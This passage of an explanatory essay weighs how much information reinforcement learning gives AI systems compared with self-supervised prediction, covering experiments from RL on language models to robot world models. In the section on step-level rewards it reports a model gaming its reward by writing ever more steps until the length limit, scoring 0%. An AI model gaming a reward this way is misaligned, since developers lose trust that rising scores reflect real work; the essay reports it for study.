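But RL did more than make the pretrained model's most likely solutions even likelier. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that does this, and it gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Solutions from the mixed method averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 token choices. The pretrained model couldn't make most of these well by itself, and using its most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7%.

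RL also cost the model some variety. In 256 attempts, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%.

### Random rewards

A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about which solutions are correct. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards often gave no gain.

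Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a common rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. Over many random updates, the rule can therefore reinforce whatever the model already does often. Qwen often wrote code in its reasoning, without running it, and the share of solutions with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

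Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

Memorization can't be the full explanation, because random rewards sometimes work on new problems. Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that stronger models suffer less from wrong rewards because they write fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested whether this explanation was enough. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical solutions with identical random rewards, one saved at the end of ordinary pretraining and the other just after the start of mid-training,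 a later stage with more carefully selected text. The mid-training version gained 4.5 points on average from one set of solutions and 13.7 from another, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since the solutions and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models.

These gains varied widely between runs and stages of mid-training. At one stage, four of eight runs scored between 59% and 77.5%, and those four accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve stages, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The best runs also overstate the gains, because researchers need the correct answers to identify them. Choosing the best of 32 runs by score can supply up to 5 bits of information.

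A higher score after RL doesn't prove that the model learned from its rewards, especially if the model is Qwen and the test is old. But correct rewards can still make a large difference. When RL was applied at the end of ordinary pretraining, OLMo-2 gained 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

### When every attempt fails

RL needs an occasional success to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that the usual methods make no progress if the starting model can't produce any correct answers. In practice, the limit is the number of attempts developers can run.

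RL might still expand the range of problems a model can solve if training proceeds in stages. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on one-step problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time.

This assumes that the model can combine the steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied three small models on artificial tasks. Some could do every step reliably but didn't improve with RL, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, RL produced large gains.

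*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a stricter test, with a programming language that the pretrained model couldn't use at all. RL did not extend the model's ability to combine commands. Earlier experiments with better results had used skills that were common in pretraining, which may be why they worked.

A few demonstrations can provide the missing first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of their ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit. The researchers trained the models on those solutions, then with ordinary RL, and repeated the cycle three times.

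Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded what a model could solve. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues observed therefore depends on how close the model starts, how long it trains and whether it gets any help with problems it always fails, and is not a general limit on RL.

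### A score for every step or token

Developers can also try to get more information from each attempt. They can score each reasoning step, or use on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores every token of a student model's attempt.

In on-policy distillation, the reward for a token is

log₂(teacher's probability) − log₂(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −3.3. "On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts, so the teacher can correct mistakes that it would never make itself.

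Thinking Machines reported that this was 50 to 100 times as fast as RL with a single final reward, according to Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*. For this 2026 student project at Stanford, Gernitis trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on competition problems, using three kinds of reward:

| Reward | How often | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
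| None (starting model) | | 37.5% |
| Whether the answer is right | Once per attempt | 52% |
| How plausible a step looks | Once per step | 0%, after a peak of 48% |
| Agreement with a teacher | Once per token | 43% |

The reward with the fewest bits worked best. The scorer for individual steps had no access to the right answer, and its rewards added up over the solution, so the model learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit before giving any answer. Distillation remained stable, but it rewarded resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness. The teacher's solutions averaged 3,200 tokens, while the student's limit was 1,536.

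Gernitis found that a rank-1 adapter matched full training with all three rewards, and took this as evidence against the bit-counting explanation of why small adapters are enough. The experiment was too small to show that. Each run produced 1,600 attempts, or at most 2.5 million tokens, and a rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million parameters. If each parameter stores 2 bits, the estimate Gernitis uses, the adapter might have had room for most of the information even when every token had a score.

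Distillation also depends on a teacher that already has the ability, so a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model can't get all of the necessary information from a teacher. Distillation can still widen what a student can do. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its pretrained version at every number of attempts they tried.

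### Depth without breadth

Ord has suggested that the shortage of bits limits how broadly a model improves, rather than how good it becomes at the tasks it trains on. DeepMind's Go program was far better than any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Its Atari programs mastered individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, gave language models knowledge of thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction. Ord expects that as developers rely more on RL, new models will have fewer abilities that surprise them.

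The 13-parameter experiment supports part of this. An adapter of 26 bytes has room for about 26 letters of text, so the model can't have learned many new facts from it. It must have become better at using what it already knew. Ord also points out that RL's greatest successes, in mathematics and software engineering, are in subjects that companies chose to train on.

The comparison with games is weaker, because the Go and Atari programs learned from scratch. A language model begins RL with broad knowledge, and a small change can affect everything it does. Strengthening its habit of checking answers, for example, takes few bits and helps in law and medicine as well as algebra. Morris and colleagues cite research in which RL generalized to unfamiliar tasks better than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. Their own model improved on several tests it hadn't trained for, though all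 were mathematical.

o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o also counts somewhat against Ord's hypothesis, since the index combines many benchmarks. But companies train for the skills that popular benchmarks measure. More recent models can't settle the matter either, because OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026 and its effects are hard to separate from those of RL.

A better test would start with two copies of one pretrained model. One copy would get RL in mathematics alone, and the other would get more pretraining with the same amount of computation. Researchers would compare the copies on hundreds of subjects that neither stage had targeted. If Ord is right, the copy with more pretraining should improve on far more of those subjects, even if it falls well behind in mathematics.

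## Reinforcement learning that learns from more than the reward

When the robot arm knocks the cup off the table, its reward of 0 doesn't show which command was the mistake, but its camera has recorded how the cup moved after every command. "Pure" reinforcement learning, the kind in LeCun's cake analogy, learns only from the reward and not from that recording. Premise 2, that rewards supply few constraints, is a fair description of this method, but many successful RL agents use other methods.

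### Judging an attempt before it ends

A value function is a network's estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Suppose the arm has often carried the cup to the middle of the table, and 80% of those attempts ended well, so the value of that position is 0.8. If the arm now gets there from an unfamiliar position that the network had valued at 0.3, the training program can raise that estimate toward 0.8 without waiting for the attempt to end. If the next command pushes the cup to the table's edge, where the value is 0.1, you can tell from the drop of 0.7 that this command was the mistake.

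*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits this technique, called temporal-difference learning, with superhuman play at backgammon. The information about success still comes from rewards in earlier attempts. But the agent has also observed that the unfamiliar position leads to a familiar one, so it can apply a single reward to many routes.

### Failures that count as successes

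*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces a way for RL agents to learn from failure. It gives the example of a hockey player who aims at the net and misses to the right, but learns how to send a puck to the right. After a failed attempt, the training program stores a second copy of the attempt in which the goal is a place that the puck did reach, so the copy counts as a success. The copy is valid training data because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses, not how those actions move the puck.

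Their simplest test amounts to a row of lights in which each action switches one light and the agent has to match a random target pattern. With 40 lights there are about a trillion patterns, and an untrained agent sees at most 41 of them in 40 steps, so finding out whether it succeeded gives it, on average, about a billionth of a bit of information. A standard RL program solved the task with up to 13 lights, and the same program with relabelling solved it with up to 50.

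The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach and lift a box into the air. The reward showed only whether the object was close enough to its target. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. On a real robot, the lifting program succeeded in two trials out of five, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small errors in the box's position.

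Rewards based on distance to the target would carry more bits, but every one the researchers tried failed on all three tasks. They suggest that such rewards penalize pushing the box the wrong way, and the arm sometimes learned not to touch the box.

Abbeel, a co-author, illustrated relabelling with his cake covered in cherries, since one failed attempt can supply a reward for every place the puck passed through. The method worked best with four or eight extra goals for each step. But these extra rewards carry no information of their own. As *GCHR* (2025) points out, the relabelled attempts succeed by construction, and a certain outcome has zero entropy. The agent learns from the record of where the puck went, which is part of its input.

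Relabelling also needs a rule that turns a situation into a goal. Such a rule is easy to define for the position of a puck but hard to define for the quality of an essay. If the real goal is far from the starting point, the agent may collect thousands of irrelevant successes. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance.

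### Four hundred extra rewards

Another approach gives the agent extra tasks that share a network with the main task. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, a DeepMind agent that played in three-dimensional mazes. In a typical maze, the agent earned 1 point for an apple and 10 for reaching the goal.

UNREAL's main extra task, pixel control, divides the middle of the screen into a 20 × 20 grid of cells. Each cell gives a reward equal to the change in its pixels since the previous frame, so the agent gets 400 extra rewards at every step. For each cell, the network learns which actions lead to the most change. The agent never uses what it learns from this task to choose actions, only to improve its features. Suppose an apple appears on the left of the screen against a plain wall. Turning left moves the apple to the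 middle and changes the central cells. To predict this, the network has to represent where the apple is, so that feature already exists when the agent first earns a point for an apple.

In a second task, the network receives three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. If one step in a hundred brings a reward, learning whether a given step does so supplies 0.08 bits on average. The training program therefore chooses its examples so that half contain a reward, which raises the average to 1 bit. A third task trains the value function further on stored experience.

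UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels, while the same agent without the extra tasks averaged 54%. It also matched the simpler agent's best result in about a tenth as many steps. The gain was large, but far from proportional to the number of extra rewards.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with other extra tasks on three levels. Predicting how the pixels would change helped less than learning to control the change. Reconstructing the whole picture sped up learning at first but led to a lower final score than using no extra task. Reconstruction gave the worst result even though it had the largest target, an 84 × 84 color picture with a raw size of about 169,000 bits. The researchers suspect that reconstruction focuses the network on irrelevant parts of the scene, because rewarding objects are rarely visible.

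### Practice inside a learned model

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can also practice without acting. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after each action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in a game and stores the frames, its actions and the rewards.
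2. The world model turns each frame into features. It learns to predict the next features from the earlier ones and the action, and to work out the reward and the frame itself from the features.
3. Starting from stored situations, the model generates 16 imagined steps. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates the value of each imagined situation.
4. The training program makes the actor's better choices more likely.

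To judge a choice, the program works backward through the imagined steps:

target now = reward + γ × [(1 − λ) × critic's value of the next situation + λ × target for the next situation]

Here γ slightly reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ sets how much the program relies on steps further ahead. Suppose the arm imagines sliding the cup to a second position and then to a third, with no reward on the way. Let γ be 1 and λ be 0.5. The critic values the second position at 0.4 and the third at 0.8. The imagined steps end there, so the target for the second position is 0.8, and the target for the first is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the critic valued the first position at only 0.3, the arm learns to make the first move more often, even though it hasn't physically moved or received a new reward.

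Using a single set of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. When Hafner and colleagues switched off parts of its training signal, they found that its performance depended mainly on the world model's unsupervised objective.

The latest version, Dreamer 4, relies more on recordings than earlier versions did. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it in three stages. It first learned to predict Minecraft videos, and needed the player's mouse and keyboard actions for only a small share of them. It then learned to imitate recorded play and to predict rewards. Finally, it practiced by RL inside its own world model, without playing the actual game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse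 and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to do it from recordings alone.

These stages closely resemble LeCun's cake, with self-supervised learning as the bulk, imitation as the icing and RL as the cherry. In the RL stage, the researchers froze the main network and trained only two small output networks. For each imagined action, the program used only whether the result was better or worse than expected, which is at most one bit of information.

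Reconstruction works in Dreamer, which seems to conflict with its failure in the UNREAL comparison. The likely difference is that Dreamer's model also predicts what each action will do, whereas the network in the UNREAL comparison only reproduced a picture. Reconstruction may still be wasteful. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces a Dreamer variant that doesn't reconstruct pixels, because doing so can make an agent focus on visually rich details that are irrelevant to its task. Earlier variants without reconstruction had consistently done worse on difficult benchmarks.

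### A thousand layers

RL networks usually have only two to five layers, while large language models can have hundreds. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) starts from LeCun's explanation that a rare reward supplies too few bits to train the many weights of a deep network. It keeps the trial and error of RL but replaces the reward with a contrastive task.

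A simulated robot first explores. A network then receives the robot's situation and action at one moment and has to pick out a later situation from the same attempt among situations from other attempts. With 512 candidates, for example, the right answer carries 9 bits, and every moment of an attempt can be used for a new question. A second network learns to choose the actions whose features best match those of the goal, so the robot learns to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations.

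The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 raised the score two- to fivefold for robot arms, more than 20-fold in long mazes and more than 50-fold for humanoid robots. Since the maximum score is 1,000, a 50-fold gain is possible only if the shallow network scored 20 or less. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. Scores in the humanoid mazes were still rising at 1,024 layers.

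Standard methods that learn value functions from rewards did not improve with more than four layers, even when they used hindsight relabelling. That fits LeCun's explanation well. But the contrastive task is also a form of classification, and Wang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that RL networks scale better when they classify than when they predict a number. Also, all the tasks were simulated and involved reaching a given state.

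Another of their experiments shows that exploration matters. One network explored and stored its experience, while a deep network and a shallow one learned only from that store. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow, because extra capacity couldn't make up for experience the explorer had never collected.

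### Where the extra information comes from

If "reinforcement learning" means everything that an acting agent learns, these methods refute premise 2, because such an agent gets far more than a few bits per episode. But nearly all of the extra information comes from what the agent observes. Dreamer's world model and the robots trained with contrastive learning are self-supervised, since their targets come from the recording. Their success supports the conclusion that the input has to be the main source of information. It is also consistent with LeCun's claim, which was only about "pure" reinforcement learning.

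UNREAL counts against treating self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL) as separate layers. It uses RL to learn from rewards that it computes from its own input, and this worked better than prediction. An agent's actions also determine what it will have to predict, whereas a network trained on other people's videos can't move a cup to test what happens.

### Rewards for the next word

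The hardest method to classify uses RL to train a language model on next-token prediction, the standard self-supervised task for text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the beginning of a text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the next token. It makes eight attempts at each position, and the reward for each is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The paper reprints LeCun's cake beside its own "Cherry Cake".

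This method is self-supervised because the target is a hidden part of the input, and it is also RL because the model learns from a reward for its own attempts. But it extracts less information from the text per unit of computation than ordinary pretraining, because the model learns only whether its guess was right, after an attempt that can run to 8,000 tokens.

The method adds a way to train reasoning. Text rarely includes the thoughts that lead from one word to the next, so ordinary pretraining has no target for them. A reward can reinforce any line of thought that leads the model to predict the right word.

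After this training, a model with 14 billion weights correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens. The original model got 20.4% when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first, so part of the training probably went into learning an unfamiliar task. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across subjects, the score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. After further RL on questions with checkable answers, the new model reached 58.3% and the original 52.7%.

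Dong and colleagues started with a model that could already reason, so their method doesn't replace pretraining, despite its name. They trained the model on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. An untrained model would have no useful reasoning to reinforce. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the pretraining loss of chess models is a good predictor of their performance after RL, and that models with more pretraining improve faster during RL.

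*RLP* (2025) describes a reward that carries more information because it measures how much a short thought reduces the surprisal of the true next token. If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit. The model doesn't have to guess the token, so it gets a graded score at every position. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), which rewards a model for predicting the next segment of a text, calls its objective "self-supervised".

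### Reward as the goal of learning

Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Sutton, a founder of modern RL, disagree with LeCun about what should drive learning. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), they and two co-authors argued that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. For example, a robot rewarded only for keeping a kitchen clean would have to recognize objects, handle them, plan its work and understand the people who cook there.

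This is compatible with the count of bits, because a reward may be enough to determine what is worth learning even if most of the information needed to learn it comes from observation. But the argument doesn't show how long an agent would take to learn those skills from reward alone.

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton object more directly to learning from human text. They argue that a model that imitates people can't discover what nobody knows yet, and that without contact with the world it becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. A model trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by making predictions, running experiments and correcting their principles.

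"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewards should come from the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, someone who eats a cake can report how it tasted, while an expert who reads the recipe can only guess whether it will be good. The paper's example of learning beyond human data is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs.

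Sutton raised another objection in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. The model learns what a person would say next, but not what would happen if it acted.

Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing", but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Texts also report the results of many experiments, so a model that predicts text well has to learn about more than people's opinions. But such a model can't test an idea that nobody has written about, and a prediction loss alone doesn't specify which outcomes are better. The echo chamber objection hardly applies to video, since the next frame shows what happened rather than what someone thought would happen.

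Sutton and LeCun both think that an intelligent system should predict the results of its actions. Sutton's slides trace AI's development in four steps, ending with "to know is to predict experience". The two disagree about whether such a system should get most of its knowledge by watching or by acting in pursuit of a reward.

### AlphaZero's 44 million games

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best evidence that an agent can learn a lot without human data. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. According to Silver and Sutton, it discovered fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go that changed the way people play.

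A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess, whose results add up to at most 70 million bits. But it also learned from every move. It searched through possible continuations before each one, and training then moved the network's move probabilities closer to the search results. The search in effect produced a soft label for every position, so AlphaZero wasn't "pure" RL either. The information came from the rules, which fit on a page, and from the enormous amount of computation used to work out their consequences.

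DeepMind generated those games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would complete about 180,000, or 0.4% as many. The resulting network could play only chess, and DeepMind trained separate ones for shogi and Go.

Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind never moved from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended real-world problems, and that human data gave language models much greater breadth. They expect future agents to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). So far, no agent has come close to a language model's breadth by learning only from its own experience.

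One obstacle is that the real world can't be sped up. A computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly thousands of times a second, but if moving a cup takes ten seconds, one robot would need 14 years to make 44 million attempts. Silver and Sutton suggest giving agents a world model that predicts the consequences of their actions, so they can plan without trying everything. Such a model would have to get most of its training information from what the agent sees after it acts.

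## Prediction as a route to autonomous intelligence

LeCun also claims that self-supervised learning from cameras and other sensors will yield world models, which machines will use to plan in situations they have never met. This is a stronger claim than saying that self-supervised learning produces good features, because a network could learn excellent features from video and still be unable to do anything with them. To plan what to do with a cup, a machine has to predict what would happen if it pushed the cup, lifted it or left it alone.

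The idea of a world model is much older than deep learning. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of outside reality and of its own possible actions, so people can try out alternatives before acting. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that it is unclear what such a model has to represent. A world model in the narrow sense, one that predicts how a situation will change after a given action, can at least be tested.

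### Planning in imagination

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Four parts do most of the work:

1. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into features that describe the current situation.
2. The world model predicts how those features will change after a proposed action.
3. The cost module gives each predicted situation a number, which is low if the situation is good. The designer fixes one part of it, much as evolution fixed hunger and pain. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate costs that will come later.
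4. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

The design also has a short-term memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other parts to the task.

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup 10 cm along a table, and its world model predicts that the cup will travel 80% as far as the arm pushes. The actor tries five pushes in imagination:

| Imagined push | Predicted movement of the cup | Cost (distance from the target) |
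|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 2.4 cm | 7.6 |
| 6 cm | 4.8 cm | 5.2 |
| 9 cm | 7.2 cm | 2.8 |
| 12 cm | 9.6 cm | 0.4 |
| 15 cm | 12.0 cm | 2.0 |

The best two pushes average 13.5 cm, so the next five guesses cluster around that length. After a few rounds, before the arm has moved, the search settles near 12.5 cm, where the predicted result matches the goal. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. In a longer task, the arm carries out only the first step of its plan, then looks again and makes a new plan, which stops small errors from building up.

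Self-supervised learning trains the perception and the world model in this design. It has no part in setting the fixed costs.

### The bytes a four-year-old has seen

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Leiphone's account of his ECCV keynote gives the numbers behind this comparison. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or 60 to 90 trillion bytes. The child's total is calculated from the two million nerve fibers mentioned earlier, each carrying one byte per second.

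Leiphone's text puts the child's waking time at 60,000 hours, which can't be right, because four years contain only 35,000 hours. LeCun probably said 16,000, which is eleven hours a day:

2,000,000 fibers × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The arithmetic is correct, but the two totals are about equal, so we can't conclude from them that one source is richer than the other. The times are very different, though. LeCun estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read the text, but the child has needed only four years to take in a similar amount of data.

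Both totals are also raw sizes, which include predictable data. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens carry about 1.1 × 10¹³ bytes of surprisal, roughly a tenth of the raw total. The total for a child's visual input would also shrink, probably much further, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. If 99% of the visual signal were predictable from what came before, about 10¹² bytes would remain, a tenth of the corrected total for text. The 99% is illustrative, but a plausible correction is large enough to reverse the comparison.

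Redundancy includes the structure that a network learns from, so it isn't all waste. But Finzi and colleagues estimate that video has less structure per token than text does.

Children born blind are a more direct test, since they receive no images through those two million fibers. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied such children for *Language and Experience* (1985) and found that, after a slow start, their language developed much like that of sighted children. They even learned to use "look" and "see" sensibly. So sight can't be necessary for learning language or ordinary knowledge of the world. But blind children also touch, hear and move around, so their success doesn't show that text would have been enough. LeCun's conclusion mentions touch as well as sight, but his calculation leaves out touch.

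A very different figure comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), in which the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit. Over a four-year-old's waking life, this rate would give

10 × 16,000 × 3,600 = 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes

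which is less than a millionth of LeCun's total and a ten-thousandth of the rate that Hinton thought the brain's synapses required. But the estimate measures what people do, and they may learn far more than they show. Someone who picks up a cup reveals a few bits about their choice and almost nothing about the knowledge they used to recognize it. So 10 bits per second isn't a ceiling on learning. It does show that the number of bytes entering the eye is a poor guide to how much a person needs in order to act.

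### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. At the resolution they mostly used, about 4 frames a second and 256 × 256 pixels, a million hours of video is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes uncompressed, about 25 times LeCun's figure for the child. If the number of bytes explained a child's common sense, V-JEPA 2 should have more common sense than the child.

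The researchers then tested whether this video training could support planning. They froze the video network and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The recordings included the arm's position in every frame, but no rewards or record of which attempts succeeded. The predictor learned to predict the features of the next frame from the current features and a movement of the arm.

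The researchers gave the arm a task by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The program scored each candidate movement by how close the predicted features were to the features of the photograph. For each movement, it predicted the results of 800 candidates and refined them ten times, which took 16 seconds.

The team tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that had imitated more than a million recorded robot attempts and then received further training on the same collection of robot recordings:

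| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, and the arm oddly succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, so the figures are best read as rough measures of particular set-ups. But V-JEPA 2's lead is large on most tasks, and the result is good evidence that a model trained mainly on video can guide simple actions in an unfamiliar room.

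People still did some of the planning. In the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. Without the intermediate photographs, the system would have had to plan further ahead, which is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. People also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

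Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model from Nvidia. Choosing each movement took four minutes, so they tested only a tenth as many candidates as with V-JEPA 2. With Cosmos, the robot never grasped the cup or placed either object. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting features, at least when a robot has to predict the outcomes of thousands of candidate movements before it moves.

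### Learning to predict and act together

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, report much higher success rates with a far smaller network. LeWAM has about 17 million weights and doesn't use internet video. It learns from recordings made in the environment where it will act, some by experts and some with random actions. The same network learns to predict the next features and to generate actions like the recorded ones. It plans as follows:

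1. The network proposes a few actions, predicts where they will lead, proposes more from there and continues until it has a complete plan. It makes many such plans at once.
2. It adjusts the actions in each plan to bring the predicted result closer to a picture of the goal.
3. It carries out the first five actions of the best plan, looks at the result and starts again.

Fu and colleagues compared it with LeWorldModel (LeWM), an earlier JEPA that starts its search from random actions:

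| Test in simulation | LeWM | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Contact-rich tasks | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Goals 100 steps away (four tasks) | 10.9% | 46.2% |

Contact-rich tasks involve touching and moving objects, for example hanging up a tool. They are hard for LeWM because most random movements never touch the right object, so the search finds nothing to improve. LeWAM starts with movements that resemble the recorded ones and plans 32 times as fast.

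Much of the gain therefore probably comes from imitation, which is closer to the icing on LeCun's cake than to the bulk. Learning to generate actions also changed the features, since linear probes could read the robot's position and actions from them more accurately. LeWAM is strong evidence that prediction helps with planning, but it provides little evidence about learning from watching, because it was trained only on its own tasks. All the comparisons in the table were also run in simulation, with the goal given as a picture. Fu and colleagues tested how well LeWAM could copy demonstrations on physical robots and found it competitive with established methods.

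### A proof and a warning about brittle models

Two preprints that LeCun's collaborators released in May 2026 bear on whether such models understand their surroundings. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that this kind of training can recover the variables that produced the images, such as an object's position and the brightness of the light.

The proof depends on how closely a feature matches between two views of the same scene, such as consecutive video frames. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, a feature proportional to it will too. A feature that depends on the variable's square will have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and one that depends on its cube will have a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Training favors features that agree between views, so it favors the undistorted variable.

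The network may still mix the variables, but only by rotating or reflecting them, which preserves distances. Suppose two situations differ by 3 units in position and 4 in brightness, so the distance between them is 5. If the network's features are 0.6 × position + 0.8 × brightness and 0.8 × position − 0.6 × brightness, the situations differ by 5 units in the first feature and 0 in the second, so the distance is still 5. Klindt and colleagues proved that a planner will choose the same actions with these features as with the true variables if its costs depend only on such distances and it has an accurate model of how actions change the features.

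The guarantee holds if the variables are independent and each follows a bell curve. Klindt and colleagues also proved that no other distribution gives this guarantee within the class of worlds they studied. A falling cup violates both conditions, because its speed depends on how far it has fallen, and its state, whole or broken, doesn't follow a bell curve. The theorem helps explain JEPA's success but doesn't show that the method recovers the variables of a real kitchen.

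The other preprint, *stable-worldmodel* by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), introduces simulated tasks in which researchers can change the colors, shapes, weights or friction of objects. The preprint warns that most tests resemble the training data, so a model can succeed by exploiting coincidences in that data. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the preprint showed that current world models remain brittle.

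Later work has reduced the problem. *LeMémoire* (2026) describes a JEPA with a memory that beat LeWM by 8.6 to 21.7 points in simulated worlds with altered physics. A version without the memory did about as well on changes within the range it had trained on, so part of the gain came from further training. The memory added 8.8 to 13.4 points when changes were larger or occurred together. LeCun and colleagues at New York University also developed AdaJEPA, which adjusts its world model while it plans, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026).

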